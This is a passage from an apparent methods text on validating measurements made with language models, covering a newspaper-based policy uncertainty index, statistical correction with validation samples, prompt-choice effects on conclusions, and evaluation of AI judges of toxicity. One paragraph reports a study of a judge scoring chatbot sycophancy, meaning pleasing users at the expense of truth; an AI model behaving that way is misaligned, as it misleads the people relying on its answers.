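Series can diverge even when researchers share a definition. Keith and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to apply Baker and colleagues' coding guide, using labels from Baker and colleagues' own readers. They ran the classifier and the keyword rule on twenty years of *New York Times* articles, and the two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.38. Neither method was obviously faulty, since on a test set the classifier agreed with the readers on 76% of articles and the keyword rule agreed with them on 70%. An economist who finds that investment falls when one of these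 series rises can't assume that the same holds for the other.

### Does the rubric capture the concept?

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises a scheme by Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2025) that helps to locate such disagreements. The scheme starts with a background concept, which is everything that different people mean by a term. The researcher selects from this a systematised concept, an explicit definition for a particular purpose. The researcher then applies the definition through a measurement instrument, which produces the measurements.

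The background concept of economic policy uncertainty includes doubt about who will make policy, what they will do and when, and what effects it will have. It may refer to the uncertainty that exists or the uncertainty that people perceive. Keith and colleagues point out that perception may be what matters, since a manager who believes policy is unpredictable may stop hiring whether or not it is. Baker and colleagues systematised the concept in a 65-page guide for the people who read the articles. For example, an article about uncertain tax revenues counts if it attributes the uncertainty to undecided policy, but not if it attributes it entirely to the state of the economy. The instrument can be a student with the guide, a list of keywords, or a language model with a prompt.

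Under this scheme, the keyword rule has a fault in the instrument when it misses an article that uses the word "unclear", because the guide would count that article. Leaving out state taxes is a choice of definition, and a better model won't change it. People who build tests for language models often skip the definition. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 such tests, more than half of which had either a contested definition of what they measured or none.

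Evidence that a definition is good has to be indirect. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that researchers should work out from theory how a construct ought to relate to other things, then check whether the measure has those relationships. Convergent evidence shows that the measure correlates with measures of related things, and discriminant evidence shows that it is distinct from things it might be confused with. No single relationship proves that a definition is good, but each one rules out some candidate measures.

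Baker and colleagues offer several pieces of convergent evidence for the index. It moves with the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing, and with how often the central bank's reports on business conditions mention policy uncertainty. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers also produce similar series. The government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 provide discriminant evidence. A news archive holds more than 8,000 articles about them, but only 1% mention both the economy and uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike. The index therefore does more than track political drama. Baker and colleagues also found that when the index rises, investment and hiring fall more at firms that depend more on government purchases, even after accounting for the VIX.

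The result about firms is the most persuasive of these, because a measure of general anxiety would be less likely to single out government suppliers. The correlation with the VIX, which Keith and colleagues put at 0.57 for 1990 to 2006, is harder to interpret because nobody had said beforehand what figure would count against the index. A correlation of 0.9 would have suggested that the index adds little to the VIX, while a low one could be explained by the VIX covering much more than policy. Dell and Rambachan add that when a measure doesn't behave as expected, the theory may be wrong.

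This kind of evidence is also of little help in choosing between similar measures. Keith and colleagues compared their classifier with the keyword rule on the *New York Times* alone by correlating each with the VIX. The classifier's correlation was 0.26, but they give the keyword rule's as 0.15 in the text and 0.37 in a table, so it isn't clear which did better. Even a clear difference would not settle whether a researcher should include state policy, because that depends on whether the study is about defence contractors or clothing shops.

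Jacobs and Wallach, who have written on measurement in computing, use the term content validity to mean that a measure captures everything it should. Content validity is often easier to check than the correlations. Anyone who reads a few dozen articles about policy will notice that journalists have many ways of saying something is uncertain without using the word "uncertain".

### Does the model follow the rubric?

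People can produce reference answers by applying a rubric. Baker and colleagues spent six months preparing an audit and another eighteen running it. Student teams read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012 and met weekly to discuss the hard ones. The researchers then tried about 32,000 combinations of policy terms and kept the one that came closest to the students' labels. From 1985 to 2012, the quarterly index built from keywords correlated at 0.86 with one built from the students' readings.

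That is much better than one would expect from the 70% match on individual articles. An index can still track uncertainty despite many wrong labels if the errors stay about the same from one quarter to the next. The figure may slightly overstate how well the keywords work, because the researchers chose the policy terms using the same audit. A more serious limit is that the students read only articles containing the economy and uncertainty words, about one in 200 in the ten newspapers. The audit could therefore test the policy terms but not show how many relevant articles the other two groups of words had missed.

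Trust (2026), in *Beyond Keywords*, tested five open language models on about 12,000 of these hand-labelled articles, using a prompt based on the coding guide. The models' agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. The best model matched the human labels on 71% of articles, while answering "no" every time would have matched on about 59%. The results show that a model can be given the rubric and still not follow it, but they don't show how well a leading model would do, because these were small models, far behind the best of late 2026. Two of the models also have identical results to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

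Finding out what mistakes a model makes and correcting for them takes less work than finding a model that makes none. The researcher needs a validation sample, a randomly drawn part of the data that people label by the best available procedure.

Suppose a model flags 18% of 100,000 articles as expressing economic policy uncertainty. Trained readers label a random 1,000 of them. In this sample the model flags 170 articles and the readers flag 120. The model has 70 false positives, articles it flagged and the readers did not, and 20 false negatives, which it missed. Write N for the number of articles, n for the size of the sample, f for the model's label (1 or 0) and y for the readers' label. The corrected share is

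θ = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f),

where the first sum runs over all the articles and the second over the sample. The first term is 18%. The second is (20 − 70)/1,000, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected share is 13%.

The difference y − f is 1 for 20 articles, −1 for 70 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0875/1,000), or about 1.8 points. Someone who took the model's labels as correct and treated the articles as a random sample would have wrongly reported 18%, with a margin of only about 0.2 points.

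The readers' labels alone would give 12%, plus or minus about 2.0 points. The corrected figure is a point higher because the model flagged 17% of the sample but 18% of all the articles, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few relevant articles. The model's 100,000 labels reduced the margin of error only from about 2.0 to 1.8 points, which the readers could have achieved without a model by labeling about 200 more articles.

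A researcher can get a more precise estimate from the same labels by using them to calculate what share of flagged and unflagged articles should count. In the sample, 100 of the 170 flagged articles were correctly flagged, and 20 of the 830 unflagged ones should have been flagged. Applying these two rates to all 100,000 articles gives an estimate of about 12.6%, with a margin of about 1.5 points. A more accurate model would reduce the margin further. If the model had made only ten wrong flags and ten misses in the sample, the simple formula would have given a margin of 0.9 points. Readers alone would have had to label more than 5,000 articles to match that.

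Statisticians knew this method long before language models. A 2023 article revived it under the name "prediction-powered inference", and Dell and Rambachan reach the same formula by treating the readers' labels as missing data. In the example, 99,000 articles lack such a label, and the model guesses it. The correction works however bad the guesses are, as long as the articles that readers labeled don't differ systematically from the rest. Selecting those articles at random ensures this, apart from chance differences that the margin of error covers.

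The correction can go badly wrong without random selection. Readers who checked only the flagged articles, because most of the others are irrelevant, would find the false positives but none of the false negatives, and would put the share at 10.6%. Dell and Rambachan warn against a similar mistake, choosing the readers' articles by keyword when the model labels every article. Articles without the keywords then have no chance of selection, and the model may make different errors on them. For this reason, the students' 12,009 articles can't validate a language model applied to whole newspapers.

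If the concept is rare, the researcher can give articles that seem likely to contain it a higher chance of selection, as long as every article has a known chance above zero. The formula then divides each difference between reader and model by that article's chance of selection, so an article with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the model is reasonably accurate. Whether that is enough depends on what the researcher wants to know. With 200 labels, the margin of error in the example would be about 4 percentage points on a share of 13%.

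An index makes this harder, because it needs a figure for every period and the model's errors may change over time. In 2008, for instance, a model might flag every mention of a bank. Spread over 25 years, the 1,000 labels come to 40 a year, and each year's corrected share has a margin of about 9 points. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (Carlson and Dell, 2025) presents a method for such cases. The researcher corrects each year's share separately, which turns the model's systematic errors into random noise, and then applies a standard adjustment for that noise when relating the index to something else, such as investment. This can correct an estimate of how investment responds to uncertainty over many years, but 40 articles are still too few to produce a reliable figure for 2008 alone.

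None of this can fix a bad rubric. Suppose a study is about shops that worry about state sales taxes, but its rubric covers only federal policy. Even if the readers apply the rubric perfectly and the correction removes all the model's bias, the result is an accurate estimate of a share that has little to do with the shops. More labels would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't make it more relevant to them.

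### How the prompt can change the conclusion

Researchers using a rubric still choose the model, the prompt wording and much else. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much these choices matter. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They ran 18 language models on these tasks with at least five reasonable prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

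They then wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with such labels, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the reference labels, which mostly came from people, and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if the two tests gave different results for whether there was a statistically significant difference, or for its direction.

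When the reference labels showed no difference, tests using labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, found one 26% of the time. When the reference labels did show a difference, the tests missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two kinds of case into an overall rate, which was 31% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the smallest models, and 53% for labels assigned at random.

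Wrong conclusions could be much more common if a researcher chose the model and prompt to get a particular result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the reference labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Even with only the seven best models, a false difference could be found 70% of the time. A reader of the finished study would see one sensible model and one sensible prompt, and couldn't tell how many others the researcher had tried.

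High accuracy did not prevent these errors. On one task, a model and prompt with an accuracy of 0.96 out of 1 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Presumably this happens when the few mistakes fall mostly in one of the groups being compared. If a model labels slightly too many Conservative sentences right-wing, it can create a difference between the parties even though nearly all its labels are correct. Whether the prompt was detailed or included examples explained almost none of the variation in errors.

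Baumann and colleagues did not recheck the published studies' own findings, and about half of the hypotheses they tested compare texts that contain some keyword with texts that don't. The tests with reference labels are also subject to chance, so a second set of equally good human labels might also reverse a result close to the threshold of significance. Error rates were highest near that threshold but remained substantial for clear-cut results. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models did better in the study, so current ones probably make fewer such errors. However, Baumann and colleagues had dropped the items on which human labellers disagreed, so the models were tested only on the easier ones.

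Dell and Rambachan reject defining the concept as whatever a particular model outputs for a particular prompt, because two researchers with different prompts would then be studying different things, and each new model would change the concept again. Agreement among several models also helps less than one would hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes (a problem that comes up again with a panel of nine AI judges).

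A validation sample addresses the problem more directly. Suppose a second researcher uses a stricter prompt on the same 100,000 articles, and the model flags only 9%. In the same sample of 1,000, it flags 80, with 10 false positives and 50 false negatives. The correction is now +4 points, so the corrected share is again 13%, even though the uncorrected figures differed by a factor of two. In practice the two corrected figures would rarely match exactly, but both would estimate the same quantity. As with any other development choice, the researcher should settle on the prompt before looking at the validation sample, or use separate labels to choose it.

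Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. Using only 100 human labels produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections of the kind described above reduced false differences to the rate the statistical test allows, but the share of real differences missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

The worked example suggests that much of the apparent loss of precision comes from comparing against an uncorrected margin of 0.2 points, which was never justified. Many differences that seemed detectable with that margin will be too small to detect with the corrected margin of 1.8 points. A researcher who needs to detect small effects has to pay for more labels or find a more accurate model.

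### Readers make mistakes too

The correction treats the readers' labels as right, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Keith and colleagues went back to the articles in the original audit that more than one student had read, and found that two students agreed 80% of the time. If every article had one right label and the students made mistakes independently and equally often, each of them would have been wrong about 11% of the time. The model in the worked example disagreed with its readers on only 9% of articles. If those readers were no better than the students, many of the model's "errors" could be theirs. (The students had a harder set of articles, since all of them mentioned the economy and uncertainty.)

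Dell and Rambachan accept that people are fallible, but reply that validation gives priority to explicit criteria, not to humans as such. The labels could also come from a scientific instrument or administrative records. Human labels are useful when other people can check them against the rubric. If a reader and a model disagree about an article, anyone can compare the article with the rubric and see which of them followed it. Sometimes it will be the model, and the researcher should then correct the label. Without a rubric, there is nothing to check a model's answer against.

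This is a good reply to the charge of favouring humans, but errors in the labels still matter. Dell and Rambachan say that labels with arbitrary errors can't correct a model with arbitrary errors. They advise keeping the sample small and spending the money on quality, with close supervision and a careful definition. In the worked example, having three people read each of 400 articles and discuss their disagreements might be better than having one person read 1,200, even though the margin of error would be wider.

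Keith and colleagues asked ten analysts and doctoral students to relabel 37 of the audited articles with much shorter instructions. On articles where the original students had been unanimous, the new readers agreed with each other only 68% of the time. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that much of the original students' agreement came from the 65-page guide and the weekly meetings, and that ordinary newspaper readers would not have shared it. Training readers this way helps produce a count that other researchers can reproduce, but the count may not capture what managers and investors perceive, because they haven't read the guide.

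Some of the disputed articles never say that a policy is uncertain. In one, the reader has to infer the uncertainty from the fact that someone wrote an opinion piece about the policy. Two careful readers can reasonably disagree about such an article, as they often do about whether a comment is toxic.

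## Toxic comments: validating an AI judge when people reasonably disagree

A company that wants to know how often its chatbot writes something toxic can't pay people to read millions of replies, so it uses another language model to rate them. This model, called an AI judge, also needs validating. Usually, several people rate each item in a test set, and evaluators treat the majority answer, called the gold label, as the reference answer. The judge's score is the share of items on which it matches the gold label, sometimes corrected for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. The company then uses the judge with the highest score.

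This works if every item has one right answer and the people in the minority got it wrong. But suppose a comment under a news story says, "Typical politician, wouldn't know the truth if it bit him." One reader sees a personal insult, another sees ordinary grumbling about a public figure, and a third may think either label is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can come from missing context, a vague definition of "toxic", or people who understand the context and the definition but still disagree.

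### Ten raters and one comment

Suppose ten people rate the comment. Four think that only "toxic" is reasonable, two think that only "not toxic" is, and four would accept either. The task is forced-choice, so each person must pick one answer. If the last four give the commenter the benefit of the doubt, 40% of the ratings are "toxic" and the gold label is "not toxic". If they prefer to be cautious, 80% are "toxic" and the gold label is "toxic", even though nobody's opinion of the comment has changed.

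If f is the fraction of those four who pick "toxic", the share of "toxic" ratings is 0.4 + 0.4f, which passes 50% once f is above a quarter. The evaluator sees only the total, and a total of 60% could come from this group if half of those four pick "toxic", or from six people who find the comment plainly toxic and four who find it plainly harmless. Adding raters would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced-choice ratings reveal what people think only if there is a separate option for every view a rater might hold. Here, raters would need a third option, "maybe", and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

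The paper also proposes response-set ratings, in which people tick every answer they consider reasonable. For this comment, 80% would tick "toxic" and 60% would tick "not toxic".

The difference matters when a company compares judges. In the table below, the people who would accept either answer pick "not toxic" when they must choose one. Each judge's percentages come from asking it about the same comment many times.

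| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Picks "toxic" if forced | Accepts "toxic" | Accepts "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Judge A reads the comment exactly as people do but picks "toxic" when in doubt. Judge B treats the comment as clearly not toxic. On forced choices, B matches people perfectly and A gets the gold label wrong. But suppose the company wants to remove any comment that at least half of people would accept as toxic. Judge A then correctly removes this one, while Judge B leaves it up.

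If Judge A had shared people's habit of picking "not toxic" when in doubt, both judges would have matched the gold label, and Judge B would not have ranked above Judge A. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that agreement with gold labels was a reasonable way to choose a judge when people and judges resolved their doubts in the same direction, but a poor one otherwise. An evaluator can't tell from forced-choice ratings which situation applies. Guerdan and colleagues recommend measuring the mean squared error between the share of people who accept each option and the share of the judge's answers that accept it. This error is zero for Judge A and 0.08 for Judge B.

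### Removing comments and counting them

A good judge for one purpose may be a bad one for another. Guerdan and colleagues therefore also measure how well a judge performs its intended task. Let pᵢ be the share of people who accept "toxic" for comment i, qᵢ the share of the judge's answers in which it accepts "toxic", and τ the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic.

Decision consistency, the measure that matters for a filter, is the share of comments for which pᵢ and qᵢ fall on the same side of τ. Prevalence bias is the share of comments with qᵢ at or above τ, minus the share with pᵢ at or above τ. It is the measure that matters to someone who only wants to know how much of a chatbot's output is toxic.

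Suppose people's ratings put 100 out of 1,000 comments above the threshold. A judge also puts 100 above it, but only 60 are the same ones. Its prevalence bias is zero, so it counts toxic comments accurately. Used as a filter, though, it would wrongly remove 40 comments and miss another 40. Its decision consistency is still 92%, because most comments are harmless and easy to classify correctly.

A validation sample can correct a model's count of newspaper articles, but it doesn't solve the problem of forced choices. The correction pulls the estimate towards the human labels, even when people would have accepted either answer and just happened to pick one.

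### The Civil Comments experiment

Civil Comments is a public collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), uses it to compare five language models as judges. The original raters each picked one answer, so nobody knows which other answers they would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues therefore assumed a probability, β, that someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then calculated each judge's decision consistency for several values of β, with a threshold of 50%.

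| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Agreement with gold labels selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row. At a β of 0.3 that is the wrong choice, because its consistency is 29 points (34%) lower than Mistral Small's. In the published version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues extend the comparison to nine models and eleven tasks, including judging whether a summary is relevant or factually consistent. The largest loss they report there is 31%.

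Mistral Small's consistency rose from 6% to 100% as β increased, even though its answers did not depend on β. That can happen only if nearly all of the comments crossed the threshold and Mistral Small had accepted "toxic" for at least 94% of the comments all along. A program that accepted "toxic" for every comment would have scored about as well.

Contested comments cross the threshold easily. If 40% of raters call a comment toxic, a β of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 60% = 18 points and takes it to 58%. For the later experiments, Guerdan and colleagues chose Civil Comments items with observed agreement between 20% and 50%. An ordinary day's comments would include many that nobody finds toxic, and an indiscriminate judge would do much worse on those. The experiment shows that selecting a judge by gold labels can lead to the wrong choice, but the 34% is a poor guide to what a typical website would lose.

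It also matters whether a β of 0.3 is realistic. Guerdan and colleagues measured β for the judges themselves by asking them for response sets, and found 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.44 for Mistral Small, 0.11 for Mistral Large, 0.06 for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two judges closest to people are both above it. This is a weak argument, since it uses the judges to fill in the human data that are supposed to validate them. The values show that models differ widely in how they handle doubt, even within the same company.

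Asking people would be better, and about 100 pairs of ratings are enough to convert an existing dataset with reasonable accuracy, according to the documentation for the code behind *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Each pair consists of a forced choice and a response set from the same person. An evaluator who can't collect that many can repeat the comparison for several values of β, as in the table, and see whether the ranking changes.

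### Slips and interpretations

Some disagreement is just error. People get tired, misread a comment or click on the wrong box. Guerdan and colleagues separate this from real differences by defining a rater's stable response set, which contains the answers that the rater would consistently accept when working carefully. Their model is

O = F E θ*,

where θ* lists the share of people with each stable response set, E holds the probabilities that a slip turns one set into another, and F holds the probabilities that a person with a given set picks each answer when forced to choose. O is the list of forced-choice shares that the evaluator sees. If one of the four people who would accept either answer overlooks the "toxic" reading, for example, the share who tick "toxic" falls from 80% to 70%.

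An evaluator can't tell from the formula which ratings were slips. One way to find out is to have the same people rate the same comments again a few weeks later, because people are more likely to repeat a considered opinion than a slip.

In the simulations, a 30% error rate in the human ratings changed the ranking of judges surprisingly little, because all the judges were compared with the same flawed ratings and the errors mostly affected them equally. The errors distorted estimates of prevalence much more, especially when they favoured one label over the other. But the result about rankings may be too optimistic. The simulated judges made no errors of this kind, and their differences from people were unrelated to the people's errors. A real judge that learned from human ratings could have learned the raters' mistakes too, and would then get credit for repeating them.

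### How steady are AI judges?

An AI judge can give the same response different scores on different runs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judges score responses to 5,000 prompts without reference answers, scoring each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave a response its most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found that judges' ratings often changed between runs, and described the ratings as "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

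The scores were badly calibrated as well, bunching near the top of the scale. Some of the judges in Girrbach and colleagues' test gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to the worse response in a pair. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the better response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and at least an equal score in 92.6%, so more than four pairs in ten were ties. (GPT-4's preferences decided which response was better, so this reference is itself a model's opinion.)

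Both problems shrink if the evaluator uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score before picking one. If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.3 to 7, 0.6 to 8 and 0.1 to 9, the weighted score is 7.8. This score is the same on every run and rarely ties with another. Weighted scores did at least as well as ordinary scores in most of the tests, though some models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

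The simpler remedy is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely word. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this cut GPT-4o mini's rate of reversed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1 mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement over five runs for every combination of twelve models and three prompts.

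The task seems to matter a great deal. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that marks for structured questions hardly changed between runs at temperature 0, while only about 10% of essay marks (out of 20) stayed the same. The model still ranked the essays fairly similarly each time, but its ranking bore almost no relation to the human markers' ranking.

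Newer models can score very consistently and still differ from human raters. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), three GPT models, including GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3 Flash checked conversations against one criterion at a time. Their chance-corrected agreement with themselves was between 0.89 and 0.97, even at a temperature of 1, but their kappa with human raters was between 0.56 and 0.75. Averaging many runs doesn't close that gap, because a judge that is two marks too harsh every time is also two marks too harsh on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

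When a comment has two reasonable readings, a judge's consistency can even be misleading. A judge that leans slightly towards "not toxic" will output that label on nearly every run at temperature 0, and its consistency will look like certainty. Asking the judge for a response set avoids this, because it can then answer "either" on every run, which is consistent and also reports the ambiguity.

### Noise or information?

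Many evaluators treat disagreement among raters as noise and average it out, for good reasons. Raters make mistakes, as MYCIN's specialists did when they contradicted themselves. A better definition often reduces disagreement, and the students who labelled newspaper articles agreed more when they had a long guide and weekly meetings. People whose comments are removed can also reasonably ask for a predictable rule.

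Others argue that the disagreement is part of the construct. If toxicity partly means the effect of a comment on its readers, and readers differ, then a label that hides the difference measures toxicity badly. Suppose two comments each get 50% "toxic" in a forced choice, so averaging gives them the same score. Every rater would have accepted either answer for the first, but half are sure the second is toxic and half are sure it isn't. A moderator could keep or remove the first comment without any rater calling the decision unreasonable, but half the raters would call either decision on the second unreasonable.

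Averaging can also make a judge look better validated than it is. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested an AI judge of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please its users at the expense of the truth. The judge matched the consensus of five human raters with a kappa of 0.78, although the raters agreed with each other much less. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was only 0.08 to 0.37, depending on the generation of chatbot. This is weak evidence about the judge, since the raters scored only 73 responses and included Keough and three family members. But a reader who saw only the 0.78 would not know how much the raters disagreed.

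Averaging is most justified for slips and for disagreements that disappear once someone clarifies the rule. It therefore makes sense to improve the definition first, then check for slips, and keep whatever disagreement is left. Collecting response sets from the start makes this easier, because raters who tick both answers show where the definition is vague. But as with the students' long guide, a very detailed definition can produce agreement that ordinary users of the site would not share.

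### Whose ratings count

Even when the ratings preserve disagreement, a company still needs a rule for deciding whether to remove a comment. Of the ten raters in the example, 80% accept "toxic" and 60% accept "not toxic", so both labels pass a threshold of 50%. The comment comes down if the rule is to remove whatever most people could reasonably call toxic, but stays up if the rule is to keep whatever most people could reasonably call harmless. Guerdan and colleagues say that forced choices underestimate toxicity, but that depends on the first rule. They describe the threshold as a policy decision, and the choice of rule is one too.

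The share of raters who accept a label depends on which raters count and how much weight each gets. Suppose a comment uses a word that many members of a minority consider an insult. Of 100 raters, 10 belong to the minority. Nine of those 10 accept the label "toxic", as do 9 of the other 90. The share who accept it is 18% if every rater counts equally, 50% if the two groups count equally, and 90% if only the minority counts.

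Someone has to make this decision whenever the groups fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If 60% of the majority had accepted "toxic", the comment would have been above 50% under any weighting, and nobody would have needed to choose. Evaluators can tell which case they have only if they record who the raters are and keep their individual answers, and a file of gold labels contains neither.

Choosing raters is fairly easy for X-rays, because radiologists are right more often than other people, but it is harder for toxicity. The people an insult targets may recognise it when others don't, which is a reason to consult them even if they are few. That doesn't settle how much weight their view should have against that of the site's other users. The people responsible for the site should decide this and write it into the intended use before they compare any judges, because a developer who chooses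 the raters afterwards can choose the ones who agree with its model.

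## Nine AI judges: estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Guerdan and colleagues could compare AI judges with people because people had already rated the comments. A company without human ratings can still run several judges on the same items and count how often they agree. If the judges err independently, those counts are enough to calculate each judge's accuracy without knowing any of the correct labels. The calculation depends on conditional independence, which means that among items with the same correct label, a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

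### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges label comments as toxic or not toxic, every comment has one right label, and each judge is as accurate on toxic comments as on harmless ones. Write p₁ for the accuracy of judge 1, and so on. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

It helps to replace each p with r = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect judge. The formula then becomes

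A₁₂ = (1 + r₁r₂)/2.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comments, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then r₁r₂ = 0.48, r₁r₃ = 0.32 and r₂r₃ = 0.24, so

r₁² = (r₁r₂)(r₁r₃)/(r₂r₃) = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64.

That makes r₁ 0.8, r₂ 0.6 and r₃ 0.4, which means the judges are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. Two judges would not have been enough, because they would agree 74% of the time if their accuracies were 90% and 80%, but also if both were about 85% accurate.

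Taking the positive square root assumes that the judges are better than chance. The agreement rates can't confirm this, because judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Judges who are usually wrong also tend to give the same answer.

The assumption of equal accuracy on both kinds of comment is easier to drop. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves that three independent, better-than-chance judges are still enough if the evaluator uses the full pattern of their verdicts. Three judges can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the share of toxic comments and two error rates for each judge. Two judges are not enough because they supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

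### Patient records and skin tests

The general method is older than language models. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their model treats the true answer as a hidden category, or latent class, and each observer's entry as a noisy measurement of it.

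The estimation procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", can start by taking each item's majority label as a guess at the truth. The program compares each observer's labels with these guesses to estimate that observer's error rates, and also estimates how common each category is. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

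The recalculation gives more accurate judges more weight. Suppose half of all comments are toxic, and the judge with 90% accuracy labels a comment "toxic" while the judges with 80% and 70% accuracy label it "not toxic". The odds that the comment is toxic are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.96 to 1. A majority vote would label the comment "not toxic", but the model gives it about a 49% chance of being toxic.

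Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests, by giving both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three independent numbers, for a total of six, and there are six unknowns if each test has the same error rates in both populations. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, using results for 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

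This match is impressive, but it covers only missed cases, not false alarms, and the proven patients came from the same sanatorium study as part of the data. It is also a little lucky, because the method assumes that the tests err independently. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine both measure a skin reaction on the arm, so a person who fails to react to one may well fail to react to the other. Language models that learned from much of the same text may similarly make the same mistakes.

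### Shared mistakes look like accuracy

Suppose three judges are each 70% accurate and make exactly the same mistakes. They always agree, so every r is 1 and each judge's estimated accuracy is 100%. The loop makes the same error, because no judge ever disagrees with the majority.

Replacing one of these judges with another that has 70% accuracy and makes independent mistakes arguably makes the result worse. The two remaining copies agree on every comment, and each agrees with the new judge on 58%. The formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for the copies and 58% for the new judge. Anyone using these estimates to improve the panel would remove the only judge that adds information.

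The formula can overestimate accuracy even when judges don't copy each other. Suppose half the comments are so easy that every judge gets them right, and the other half are so hard that every judge guesses. Each judge is 75% accurate. Any two agree on all the easy comments and half the hard ones, or 75% overall, which the formula converts to an estimated accuracy of 85%. The judges guess independently, but they all do badly on the same comments, so their errors are correlated overall and the formula's independence assumption fails.

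The judges may also share a misunderstanding of the concept. If all three respond mostly to swear words, their agreement shows how well they detect swearing. The model's hidden category is whatever best explains the agreement, which may not be toxicity. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derives formulas for three medical tests, describes the estimates as reasonable under independence but says that they "clearly have no basis when it fails".

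### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a panel of nine AI judges was from independent. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. The reference label for each item in these three tasks was the majority answer of 100 people. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies.

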